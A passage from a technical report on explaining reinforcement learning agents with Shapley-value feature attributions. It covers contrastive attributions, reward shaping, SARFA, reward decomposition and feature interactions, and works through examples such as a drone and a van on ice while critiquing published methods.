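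Once the passenger is on board, the destination and the passenger's location contribute most to the choice of action, in similar amounts. The passenger's location, which is now "in the taxi", raises the predicted return.

The 2023 paper also reported a negative attribution for the destination before the pick-up, but this attribution was for the return obtained. In the same state, $y$ received a larger share of the return than $x$. According to the paper, this is because a taxi with access to $x$ but not $y$ might act as if it had reached the passenger, try to pick them up in the wrong place and lose 10 points.

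Beechey and colleagues have since corrected this result. They had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, and $x$ contributes more than $y$. They think the mistaken explanation relied on only some of the coalitions. Each Shapley value averages many changes, so it is often easy to find a change that fits a given sign or ranking, even when that sign or ranking is wrong. They advise testing such explanations, as they did for Minesweeper with a check described later.

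### Action numbers and steering angles

Many policy networks output an action directly instead of a probability for each action. If the actions are discrete, the output is usually an index, such as 0 for North, 1 for East, 2 for South and 3 for West. These numbers are only labels, and Beechey and colleagues (2023) point out that adding them is meaningless.

Suppose the action indices are 0 for North, 1 for East and 2 for South, and an agent goes North in half of its states and South in the other half. The average index is 1, which stands for East, a direction the agent never takes. In a state where the agent goes South, the attributions add up to 2 − 1 = +1. If a programmer swaps the indices for North and South, the attributions in that state add up to 0 − 1 = −1, although the agent behaves as before.

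Explaining action probabilities instead avoids this problem. The same agent goes South with probability 1 in this state and 0.5 on average, so the attributions for South add up to +0.5 however the actions are numbered. This also works for deterministic agents, because their action probabilities are all 0 or 1 and can be averaged meaningfully. However, each action needs its own set of attributions.

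Continuous actions such as torques and steering angles are real quantities, so averaging them can make sense. A common policy for such actions draws them from a normal distribution with a state-dependent mean and fixed variance. The behaviour game of Beechey and colleagues then divides this mean instead of an action probability, so an attribution has the unit of the action. If positive steering angles mean right, an attribution of −4 degrees means that the feature moves the steering 4 degrees to the left on average. It does not mean that the feature is bad or that the agent steers less. Counting left as positive instead would change the sign of every attribution without changing the car's path.

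The attributions can have a negative total even when the car turns right. On a circuit with mostly right-hand bends, the average steering angle might be +3 degrees. If the car steers at +1 degree, the attributions add up to −2 because it is turning right less sharply than average.

Some continuous actions have no sensible average either. A compass heading of 359 degrees and one of 1 degree both point almost north, but their average is 180 degrees, which is south.

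Averaging can also distort attributions in the outcome game. Beechey and colleagues suggest extending this game to continuous actions by letting the agent act around the averaged mean, but they leave the details to future work and give no worked example. Suppose a car swerves left around some obstacles and right around others, by equal amounts. When no features are known, the average action is to go straight ahead, so the car would hit the obstacle, and its features would get large positive outcome attributions. With two discrete actions, the car would instead choose left or right at random, and it would be safe if both sides were clear.

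### The criticism of earlier SHAP studies

Several studies from 2020 and 2021 applied SHAP to value functions, including one on power grids by Zhang and colleagues and one on traffic signals by Schreiber and colleagues. In this report's terms, they computed the marginal version of prediction attributions. Beechey and colleagues object to reading these attributions as explanations of what an agent does or how well it performs.

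Attributions from the prediction game cannot measure how much the agent relies on a feature. A value function estimates the return of the agent's original policy, which sees every feature. The prediction game hides a feature only when estimating that return, so it never changes what the agent sees or does. In Gridworld-A, for example, $y$ has nonzero prediction attributions although the agent always goes North.

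Beechey and colleagues went too far in 2023 when they concluded that these explanations have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". All three signs agree at the second road junction and on the last Mastermind board, and an agent trained by Q-learning chooses its actions by comparing value estimates. The 2025 paper warns more carefully that reading prediction attributions as explanations of behaviour risks misunderstanding the agent. A prediction attribution may have the same sign as a behaviour or outcome attribution, but the only way to check is to calculate the other attribution.

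Most of the evidence comes from small tasks where exact calculation is possible, and the 2023 paper evaluates its outcome attributions largely by whether they match human intuition. Neither paper tests whether these explanations help people understand agents better. The objection follows from what a value function estimates, so it doesn't depend on any experiment.

Other studies applied SHAP to policies, which is closer to explaining behaviour. Beechey and colleagues accept this for continuous actions, where it matches their own method with the variance set to zero. For discrete actions, they criticise studies that attribute the index of the chosen action. Rizzo and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by attributing action probabilities, but they did not specify which states they averaged over, so readers cannot tell what baseline a positive attribution is relative to.

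In 2022, Wäldchen and colleagues instead trained the policy and the value function with some features hidden. They limited the number of hidden features to keep training stable. Beechey and colleagues object that a feature's importance may appear only when many others are missing, for example when several features carry the same information.

### What value attributions show about the critic

Prediction attributions are the right tool for questions about the estimate itself. Many agents consist of two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the return. The critic's estimates help train the actor, so an engineer may want to know what the estimates depend on.

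In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found positive prediction attributions for opened squares and negative ones for unopened squares. The value function has learned that a board with more open squares usually leaves less uncertainty about where the mines are. The attributions reflect this, but they do not explain which square the agent opens next.

A prediction attribution can also reveal a mistake. Suppose a delivery robot was trained mostly on quiet mornings, and the time of day has a large positive attribution in its critic. This means the critic predicts higher returns in the morning. An engineer can check whether they really are higher by comparing the returns the robot collects at different times. The attributions alone don't show this, because they divide up the critic's estimate whether or not it is correct.

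Errors in the critic's value estimates can affect behaviour through training. Many methods score an action by adding its reward to the critic's estimate for the next state. If the critic overrates states with a certain feature, the actor can learn to choose actions that lead to those states. An attribution of the critic's estimate shows where to look for such an error, but it doesn't show whether the error has affected the actor.

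*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes its attributions directly from the critic. Its critic is a kernel model, whose output is a weighted combination of functions of the state. The average over unknown features is then a product of the critic's weights $w$ and a vector $\mu_C(s)$ that represents what is known:

$$v_s(C) = \langle w, \mu_C(s) \rangle$$

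The method has a marginal and a conditional variant. In both, the result is a share of the critic's estimate, and the formula does not use the actor's action probabilities.

Prediction attributions can also help someone who only watches the agent. A passenger in the autonomous vehicle can use the distance on a sign to predict the rest of the journey, whether or not the vehicle reads the sign. The attribution of −0.25 at the first junction is correct for the passenger's forecast, because 10 miles is further than usual.

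Once training is over, an actor-critic agent can choose its actions without consulting the critic, but a Q-learning agent still needs its value estimates.

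## Whether a feature favours one action over another

A greedy agent's choice depends only on the differences between action values. If every action value in a state rose by 10 points, the agent would still take the same action. An attribution of $Q(s,a)$ explains the value of $a$ alone, so a feature can have a negative attribution for $a$ and still favour $a$ over every other action, if its attributions for those actions are more negative.

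Suppose a drone can fly low (action $a$) or high (action $b$). The feature $x_1$ is 1 if there is a headwind, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a charging point on the low route. Each feature is 1 half the time, independently of the other, and the action values are

$$Q(s,a) = -4x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad Q(s,b) = -6x_1$$

Both values are additive, so each attribution is the feature's term minus the average of that term. In state (1,1), with a headwind and a charging point, this gives:

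| | Value | Baseline | Attribution of headwind | Attribution of charging point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly low | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fly high | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Low minus high | +4 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The headwind has an attribution of −2 for flying low because it makes flying low worse than usual. It still favours flying low over flying high, because it makes flying high even worse.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

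The last row of the table contains contrastive attributions, which divide the difference between two action values among the features. By linearity, we can get them by subtraction:

$$\phi_i(Q_a - Q_b) = \phi_i(Q_a) - \phi_i(Q_b)$$

This holds for both the marginal and the conditional version, provided both attributions use the same background states. Suppose an engineer takes the background states for flying low from one log, where the headwind blows in 50% of the states, and those for flying high from a second log, where it blows in 90%. The headwind's attribution for flying high is then −6 × (1 − 0.9) = −0.6. Subtracting this from the −2 for flying low gives −1.4, which has the wrong sign. If the engineer uses one log for both actions, the headwind favours flying low by 1 with the first log and by 0.2 with the second.

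A contrastive attribution still has a baseline, which is the average gap between the two actions. Flying low is better by 2 points on average and by 4 points in state (1,1), so the attributions in that state add up to +2. In state (0,1), the air is calm and flying low is better by 2 points, so the drone still flies low. The calm air gets −1 because a headwind would have increased the lead. A negative attribution therefore means that the feature makes $a$'s lead smaller than usual, but $a$ may still be the better action.

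In Gridworld-A, the small maze from earlier, North scores 1 point higher than East in all four squares. Both coordinates therefore have a contrastive attribution of 0, and the whole preference for North is in the baseline, which is the average gap between the two actions. Anyone who reports contrastive attributions should also report this gap.

Behaviour attributions also explain the choice of action, but for a greedy agent they depend only on which action has the highest value. If the drone flies low whenever the two values are equal, it flies low in all four states, and every behaviour attribution is 0. The contrastive attributions show how the features change the margin between the two values.

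### Reward shaping can flip the sign for one action

Designers often add rewards for partial progress because agents learn slowly when rewards are rare. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. In their method, potential-based reward shaping, the designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, the additions contribute

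$$\sum_{k} \gamma^k\bigl(\gamma\Phi(S_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(S_{t+k})\bigr) = -\Phi(S_t)$$

to the return. The potential of each later state occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. The potential must be zero in the state where the episode ends. If the episode never ends, the result still holds when $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

The new action values are therefore $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Because $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, the greedy choice and the gaps between actions do not change.

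The attributions for a single action do change. With the potential $\Phi(s) = -6x_1$, the drone's action values become

$$Q'(s,a) = 2x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad Q'(s,b) = 0$$

The headwind's attribution for flying low is now +1 instead of −2, and its attribution for flying high is 0 instead of −3. The difference is still +1.

A designer can choose almost any function of the state as the potential, and so can give a feature either sign for a single action without changing the drone's behaviour. The sign for one action therefore cannot show what the agent prefers. (In practice, two networks trained with and without shaping would also differ because of chance and learning errors.) The same problem affects policy networks that convert raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

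### Counterfactual Shapley Values

In *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define Shapley games for the difference between the best action $a^*$ and an alternative $a$. They argue that the framework of Beechey and colleagues cannot directly explain why an agent prefers one action to another. That is true of a single attribution, but subtracting a feature's attribution for one action from its attribution for the other gives an answer.

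Their first characteristic function is the gap between two actions, and their second averages this gap over the alternatives:

$$v(C) = Q^C(s_C,a^*) - Q^C(s_C,a), \qquad \bar v(C) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\bigl(Q^C(s_C,a^*) - Q^C(s_C,a)\bigr)$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions, and $Q^C$ contains the values learned by training on only the features in $C$. The objections to retraining described earlier therefore apply to this method. Each function also has a variant that replaces the action values with the values of the states the actions lead to.

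Shi and colleagues set the worth of the empty coalition, $v(\emptyset)$, to 0 instead of the average gap $B$. The attributions then conveniently add up to the whole gap in the current state. But $v(\emptyset)$ enters every feature's Shapley value with weight $-1/n$, so this choice adds $B/n$ to the attribution of each of the $n$ features. In Gridworld-A, it would give each coordinate an attribution of +0.5 for going North instead of East, although neither coordinate affects the gap.

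Their main example is a grid with three rows and three columns of ordinary squares. Each move costs 2 points, the goal gives 15, and moving right is best everywhere. They report these attributions for moving right from the centre square:

| Alternative | Attribution of row | Attribution of column |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Down | −1.2 | +3.2 |
| Left | 0 | +4.0 |
| Average of the three | −0.1 | +2.7 |

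Moving up and moving down are each 2 points worse than moving right, but the row gets opposite signs for them. This happens because the table uses the variant with state values, which subtracts one square's attribution from another's. The row's attribution is 3.2 in the square above, 5.5 in the square below and 4.3 in the square to the right, which gives 4.3 − 3.2 = +1.1 for moving up and 4.3 − 5.5 = −1.2 for moving down. The signs mostly reflect the squares the agent could move to rather than the row it is in.

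With action values and an averaged baseline, both coordinates would get an attribution of 0 when moving right is compared with moving up or down, because moving right is worth 2 more than either in every square. The agent moves right in every column, so it needs neither coordinate to choose an action. Shi and colleagues, however, conclude from the table that the column matters more than the row for choosing the best action.

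They also apply the method to FrozenLake, Taxi, Minesweeper and a pendulum. For the pendulum, they divide the range of torques into 11 actions and compare the strongest positive torque with the average of the others. In one state, the cosine of the angle has an attribution of +5.0, the sine −0.76 and the angular velocity −1.15.

The Taxi results are harder to use. When the taxi has reached the destination with the passenger on board, the best action is to drop the passenger off. The destination has the only positive average attribution, +0.2, and Shi and colleagues call it crucial to the decision. But the four attributions add up to about −1.5. These signs are not reliable, because under the paper's definitions the total should equal the best action's average lead, which cannot be negative.

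All of these experiments are worked examples. Shi and colleagues did not check the signs against changes in the agent's behaviour or test the explanations on users. Shi and Liu (2025) published a later version under the same title, with experiments in similar environments.

### Which alternative to compare with

The dice game shows how much the answer can depend on the alternative. In state (3,6), the optimal policy re-rolls the 3, which has a value of 0.67. Subtracting the conditional attributions of each alternative gives:

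| Alternative | Its value | Attribution of the 3 | Attribution of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-roll both | 0.36 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| Keep both | 0.33 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Re-roll the 6 | 0.22 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Average of the three | 0.30 | +0.18 | +0.20 |

Re-rolling both dice has the same value in every state, so its attributions are zero and the first row equals the earlier attributions for re-rolling the 3. The 6 is the reason to re-roll only one die rather than both.

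The 3 becomes the main reason to re-roll the first die when the alternative is keeping both dice. Its attribution is −0.378 for keeping both and −0.014 for re-rolling the first die, so it favours the re-roll by 0.364.

The average makes the two numbers look about equally important, although they matter for different comparisons. An action that the agent would never take can also dominate the average. Suppose the drone has a third action $c$ with the value $2x_1 - 20$. The headwind's attribution for $c$ is +1, so the difference for flying low over $c$ is −2 − 1 = −3. Averaging this with the +1 for flying low over flying high gives −1, so the headwind appears to count against flying low because of an action that is 16 points worse in state (1,1).

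If a user asks "why not $b$?", $b$ is the right alternative. Otherwise, the second-best action is a sensible default, because a greedy agent would take it if the best action were unavailable. But the second-best action differs between states, so a chart covering many states would mix different comparisons.

The two actions being compared must stay the same across all background states. If the program instead picks the best and second-best actions separately for each background state, the attributions explain how clearly the agent prefers its top action, whichever action that is. The gap between the two actions is then never negative, and a positive attribution no longer means that the feature favours a particular action.

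Another option is the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which compares an action with the agent's normal behaviour in the same state. Shaping lowers both terms equally, so it doesn't change the advantage. But for a greedy agent, the chosen action has an advantage of 0, so its attributions add up to the average loss from taking that action across the background states.

Some actions, such as a particular chess move, are also legal in only a few states. A Shapley calculation requires a value for the move in every background state, but the network's output may be meaningless in states where the move is illegal.

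### Comparing one chess move with all the others

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA), a method that scores features by how much they support the chosen action over its alternatives. It doesn't use Shapley values. For the chosen action $\hat a$ and one feature, it works as follows:

1. Remove the feature from state $s$ to get a new state $s'$, for example by taking a piece off a chessboard. Keep only the actions that are legal in both states.
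2. Convert the action values in each state into relative scores with the softmax function:
$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$
3. Calculate how much the removal lowers the score of the chosen action, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$.
4. Convert the values of the other actions into scores in the same way, leaving out $\hat a$. Measure how much these scores change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if they stay the same, and set $K = 1/(1+D)$.
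5. Combine the two results in their harmonic mean, $S = 2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$.

The third step tests for what Puri and colleagues call specificity. In one of their chess positions, White moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. Removing the white queen lowers the values of all White's moves by roughly the same amount. Earlier methods highlight the queen because they measure changes in the values themselves, but SARFA gives it a low score. The softmax also removes the effect of shaping, since the factor $e^{-\Phi(s)}$ is common to all actions.

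For the drone in state (1,1), the score of flying low is 0.98 with the headwind and 0.88 without it, so $\Delta p$ is 0.10. There is only one other action, so $K$ is 1, and SARFA gives the headwind a score of 0.18. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues uses the change in the chosen action's value, which is −2 − 2 = −4, so it does not show that the headwind favours flying low.

However, SARFA scores depend on the unit of reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the drone behaves as before, but both softmax scores become so close to 1 that the headwind's SARFA score is almost 0. The headwind's contrastive Shapley attribution stays positive, rising from +1 to +10.

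The fourth step, which tests for relevance, is questionable. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn raises the value of a different bishop move but leaves the chosen move's value unchanged. Puri and colleagues regard the pawn as irrelevant to the chosen move. But the pawn helps explain why White did not play the other bishop move, and it would get a positive effect if the chosen move were compared with that one.

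SARFA scores lie between 0 and 1, so the method cannot give a negative score to a feature that counts against the chosen action. It also removes only one feature at a time. In chess, it removes only pieces, so it cannot score an empty square that makes a move possible.

Puri and colleagues tested the scores as highlights on chess puzzles. Forty players with ratings from 1600 to 2000 saw 15 puzzles, each either without highlights or with those of one of three methods:

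| Highlights | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes Iyer and colleagues' highlights as marginally better than none, which contradicts these figures. The study supports using SARFA to point out important pieces, but it did not test whether players could tell which move a piece favours.

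*Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) comes closer to answering that question by labelling each feature with the action it supports most. In a visual check of a single state from a game where an agent collects food, SARFA and one other method linked the food to the west with moving west. Three other methods linked some food to moves that could not reach it.

### Splitting the value by type of reward

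Reward decomposition explains a preference by the kinds of reward that each action is expected to bring. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, published in 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues divide the reward into types that people can understand. The action value then splits in the same way:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Every part must estimate future rewards under the same policy $\pi$. If each part were instead based on a policy that maximises only that part's type of reward, the parts would not add up to the agent's action value.

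To compare two actions, we subtract their values for each type of reward. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues) gives an example in which an agent gains points for fruit and loses points to lightning. If going up instead of left gains 5 more points from apples and 1 more from pears, but loses 3 more to lightning, then going up is better by 3 points.

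When there are many types of reward, the full list is tiring to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore propose a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the apples are enough, because their advantage of 5 is greater than the total disadvantage of 3.

A plus in such a list means that, in this state, the agent expects more of that reward from going up than from going left. The comparison involves no other states, and the numbers add up to the total gap between the two actions. They don't show which features cause the gap, so reward decomposition complements feature attribution.

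Contrastive attribution can also be combined with splitting the reward into types. Linearity allows us to attribute the difference between the two actions to the features separately for each reward type, then add up the results. If a headwind contributes +3 to the preference for flying low through energy use and −2 through collision risk, its overall contrastive attribution is +1. The trade-off between energy use and collision risk is visible only in the separate attributions.

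The designer normally has to choose the types of reward before training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to a broad class of actor-critic algorithms and uses the separate estimates to find problems in training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several studies that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

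A 2019 user study by Anderson and colleagues compared explanations of single decisions and found that reward decomposition helped people understand an agent's behaviour. The 2022 paper *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites the study to support its conclusion that such explanations may help laypeople, but adds that people need further explanatory steps before they can act on them.

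### Simpler policies built from attributions

If attributions show what pushes an agent toward each action, they might also help to locate the states where its choice changes. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, use this idea to replace a neural network with a short formula. Their method, SILVER, has four steps:

1. Compute the attributions of the policy's output in many states, and treat each state's attributions as a point in space.
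2. Sort the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, find points about equally far from both centres, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a line or plane through those states, and use it as the boundary between the two actions.

Li and colleagues code two actions as −1 and 1, so a positive attribution means that the feature favours the action coded as 1. The sign depends on this coding, as it does whenever numbers represent actions.

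In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. For an agent trained by deep Q-learning, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle a coefficient of −1.09, while ReShap's gives it +3.97. The signs differ because a high result means "left" in SILVER's formula and "right" in ReShap's. Under both formulas, the agent pushes the cart right when the pole leans right.

Li and colleagues tested their formulas over 10 episodes per agent. In CartPole, all three formulas reached the maximum return of 500, as the original agents did. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, two formulas got higher returns than the networks they came from and one got a slightly lower return. A perfect copy would have had the same return as its network on average. Li and colleagues do not report how often the formulas chose the same action as the networks.

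Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence about the signs of individual attributions. If a policy always outputs −1 or 1 and its average output is $m$, the efficiency property means that the attributions sum to $-1-m$ for the first action and $1-m$ for the second, so the sum alone is enough to identify the action. A method that assigned the whole sum to one arbitrary feature would separate the two actions just as well, although its attributions would be useless as explanations. The individual attributions do affect which states SILVER selects as boundary points, but a poor selection may be good enough for a simple task.

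With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, and its position no longer shows which action the agent takes. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* solves this by labeling each boundary state with the action the original policy takes there. It uses one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 boundary states for Ms. Pac-Man (9 actions) and 153 for Road Runner (18 actions).

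The simpler policies trained on these states did not always both match the original policy closely and earn a good return. In Ms. Pac-Man, one chose the same action as the original in 82.9% of states but performed poorly. In Road Runner, another agreed with its original in only 54.7% of states but had a higher return.

*ReShap* drops the search for boundary states. It trains the simpler policies on every recorded state and the original agent's action there, and uses attributions only to describe the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, its decision trees almost exactly matched the returns of two of the original agents. In Road Runner, the trees reached 98.9% and 102.7% of the original returns. (The third agent always took the same action in both games, so copying it was trivial.)

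The results for a lunar landing task were more mixed. A decision tree matched the agent trained by deep Q-learning in 78.0% of states but reached only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression matched the agent in 73.0% of states and reached 198.4% of its return.

None of these *ReShap* results test the signs of its attributions, because reversing every sign would produce the same simpler policies. The human studies do not test the signs either, because participants worked out which action a decision tree would choose, which does not require reading an attribution. The SILVER study with guided labelling had 30 participants, and the *ReShap* study had 50.

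## How interactions between features distort signs

In the drone example, each action value was a sum of one term per feature, so a headwind had the same effect with or without a charging point. Few learned value functions are this simple. For example, high speed helps a delivery van reach its customers sooner on a dry road but can make it crash on an icy one. An attribution for speed averages over dry and icy roads, so it can have the wrong sign for the road the van is on.

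An interaction is the part of the features' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. Shapley values fold each interaction into the attributions of single features, so the interaction is not visible on its own.

### Each feature gets half of the interaction

With two features, feature 1 can become known first or second. If it comes first, it changes the estimate by its separate effect, $e_1 = v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$. If it comes second, it changes the estimate by $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})$. The difference between these two changes is the interaction:

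$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

Feature 1 therefore contributes $e_1$ in one order and $e_1 + I$ in the other. The same holds for feature 2, because swapping the features leaves $I$ unchanged. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1 = e_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \phi_2 = e_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

In the dice state (3,6), the interaction is 0.67 − 0.45 − 0.90 + 0.66 = −0.02. Half of that is far too small to change the sign of either feature's attribution.

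A large enough interaction can distort the sign of an attribution. Suppose feature 1 raises the estimate by $e_1$ on its own, but the interaction with feature 2 is negative. If the interaction is smaller than $e_1$ in size, feature 1 raises the estimate whether it is learned before or after feature 2, so its positive sign is accurate. If the interaction is between $e_1$ and $2e_1$ in size, the attribution is still positive, but learning feature 1 lowers the estimate once feature 2 is known. Beyond $2e_1$, the attribution is negative even though feature 1 raises the estimate on its own.

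### Driving fast on ice

Let $x_1$ be 1 if the van is travelling at high speed and $x_2$ be 1 if there is ice on the road. The value of driving on is

$$Q = 2x_1 - 3x_1x_2$$

The van travels fast in half of the states it visits, and a tenth of the states have ice, independently of speed. Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. In state (1,1), fast on ice, the coalition values are:

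| Known features | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 2(0.5) − 3(0.5)(0.1) = 0.85 |
| Speed only | 2 − 3(0.1) = 1.70 |
| Ice only | 2(0.5) − 3(0.5) = −0.50 |
| Both | 2 − 3 = −1.00 |

The separate effect of speed is 1.70 − 0.85 = +0.85 and that of ice is −0.50 − 0.85 = −1.35. The interaction is −1.00 − 1.70 + 0.50 + 0.85 = −1.35. The attributions are therefore

$$\phi_{\text{speed}} = 0.85 - 0.675 = +0.175, \qquad \phi_{\text{ice}} = -1.35 - 0.675 = -2.025$$

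The attributions add up to −1.85, which is the value of −1 minus the baseline of 0.85, so the calculation is correct. But speed has a positive attribution even though slowing down in this state would raise $Q$ from −1 to 0.

These are the attributions in all four states:

| State | $Q$ | Attribution of speed | Attribution of ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ice | −1 | +0.175 | −2.025 |
| Fast, dry | 2 | +0.925 | +0.225 |
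| Slow, ice | 0 | −0.175 | −0.675 |
| Slow, dry | 0 | −0.925 | +0.075 |

On a dry road, the attribution for speed is correctly positive when the van drives fast and negative when it drives slowly. The signs are the same on ice, even though driving slowly is better there. When the van is slow, ice makes no difference to $Q$, yet its attribution is −0.675. This value comes entirely from the ordering in which ice is revealed before speed, when the van might still be travelling fast.

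The sign for speed depends on how common ice is. If ice occurs in a share $q$ of states and the van is fast in a share $p$, the attribution of high speed on ice is

$$\phi_{\text{speed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\bigl[(2-3q) + (2-3)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)(1-3q)$$

The first term in the square brackets is the advantage of high speed when the road condition is unknown, and the second is its advantage on known ice. With $p = 0.5$, the attribution is $0.25(1-3q)$. It is positive if ice occurs in fewer than a third of states, zero at a third and negative above that. The van's usual speed affects the size of the attribution but not its sign.

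An engineer who explains the same icy moment with a summer log and then a winter log can get opposite signs for speed, even if the van drove fast equally often in both. This cannot happen with an additive value function, because the attribution of speed then depends only on the speeds in the log. The zero at one third is just as misleading, since slowing down would still be worth a full point.

### Joint effects of several features

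With more than two features, there can be joint effects of three or more. Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, separate them all. The dividend of a coalition is what remains of its worth after subtracting the dividends of all smaller coalitions inside it. In closed form, it is

$$a(C) = \sum_{T \subseteq C} (-1)^{|C|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The dividend of the empty coalition is the baseline, that of a single feature is its separate effect, and that of a pair is the interaction $I$. The worth of any coalition is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, including the coalition itself.

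The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \ni i} \frac{a(C)}{|C|}$$

To see why, consider a game whose value is 1 if all members of $C$ take part and 0 otherwise. Players outside $C$ change nothing, so they get 0 by nullity. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares sum to 1 by efficiency, so each is $1/|C|$. Every characteristic function is a sum of such games weighted by the dividends, so by linearity each player's total is the same weighted sum of its shares.

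In the parliament from the beginning, each party has a dividend of 0 because it cannot pass a vote alone. Each pair has a dividend of 1. The three parties together are also worth 1, so their dividend is 1 minus the pairs' total of 3, or −2. Each party receives half the dividend of each of its two pairs and a third of the dividend of the group of three, which gives it ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓.

Splitting joint effects equally can turn several signs at once. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use this function of three features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

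$$F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$$

If $c = -6$, each of the three features has a Shapley value of 1 − 6/3 = −1, even though it raises $F$ by 1 in four of the six orders, when it joins first or second. In the other two orders it joins last and lowers $F$ by 5.

A negative attribution therefore does not mean that a feature usually lowers the estimate. In the 16-feature Minesweeper game, each square's attribution contains shares of 32,768 dividends, and we cannot tell from its sign alone whether most of the dividends have the same sign or two large ones nearly cancel.

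### Signs from partial information the agent never has

Some signs come entirely from coalitions that leave out a feature the agent always sees. Beechey and colleagues give an example in a gridworld with five states. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 is directly east of state 1, and the path then leads north through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Each action gives a reward of −1, even if the agent bumps into a wall and stays where it is, and reaching the goal adds 10. The optimal policy goes East from state 1 and North from every other state. The agent spends 1/7 of its time in state 1 and 2/7 in each of states 2, 3 and 4.

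The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. In state 2, the agent should go North, which gives a return of 7. If it sees less, it sometimes tries to go East, hits the wall and loses a point:

| Coordinates visible in state 2 | Probability of North | Return obtained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6/7 | 6.83 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 7 |
| $y$ only | 2/3 | 6.5 |
| Both | 1 | 7 |

States 1 and 2 have the same $y$, so an agent that sees only $y$ might be in state 1, where East is the correct action. Seeing $y$ first lowers the return by 0.33, but seeing it after $x$ changes nothing because $x$ already rules out state 1. The outcome attribution of $y$ is the average of these two changes, about −0.17, while that of $x$ is +0.33.

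Beechey and colleagues describe this as a negative influence of $y$ on the return, which is correct as an average over coalitions. But the agent they explain always sees both coordinates, and hiding only $y$ from it in state 2 would leave the return at 7. The negative sign comes from the case where the agent cannot see $x$.

The colour's attribution of +0.125 for going West, in the gridworld where an agent moves clockwise around four squares, is a similar case for behaviour. The features are the number of the square and its colour. In state (3, green), the agent always goes North, so its probability of going West is 0. For West, the coalition values are:

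| Known features in (3, green) | Probability of West |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Number only | 0 |
| Colour only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

Learning the colour first raises the action's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, while learning it after the number changes nothing. The colour's attribution is the average of these two changes, +0.125, even though the policy never takes this action in this state. The number's attribution is −0.375, so the two add up to −0.25, the drop in probability from 0.25 to 0.

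The value +0.125 means only that green squares in general are more likely to be ones where the agent goes West. A reader could easily take it to mean that the green colour inclines the agent to go West.

Small coalitions are the source of the misleading signs, but they are needed to give credit to features that carry the same information. Measuring only what happens when the last feature becomes known would give 0 for $y$ in state 2 and for the colour here, but it would also give 0 for both the direction and the distance at the first junction in the road sign example. Either of these is enough to identify where the vehicle is, so hiding just one changes nothing, yet the vehicle needs at least one of them to determine where to turn.

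### Reporting interactions as separate numbers

In both gridworld cases, a feature's separate effect and its interaction with another feature cancel once all features are known. The coordinate $y$ has a separate effect of −0.33 and an interaction of +0.33 with $x$. The colour has a separate effect of +0.25 on going West and an interaction of −0.25 with the number. Reporting the two numbers separately shows the cancellation. A Shapley value hides it because it includes only half of the interaction.

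For the van on ice, a report would contain three numbers:

| Effect | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|
| High speed | +0.85 |
| Ice | −1.35 |
| High speed and ice together | −1.35 |

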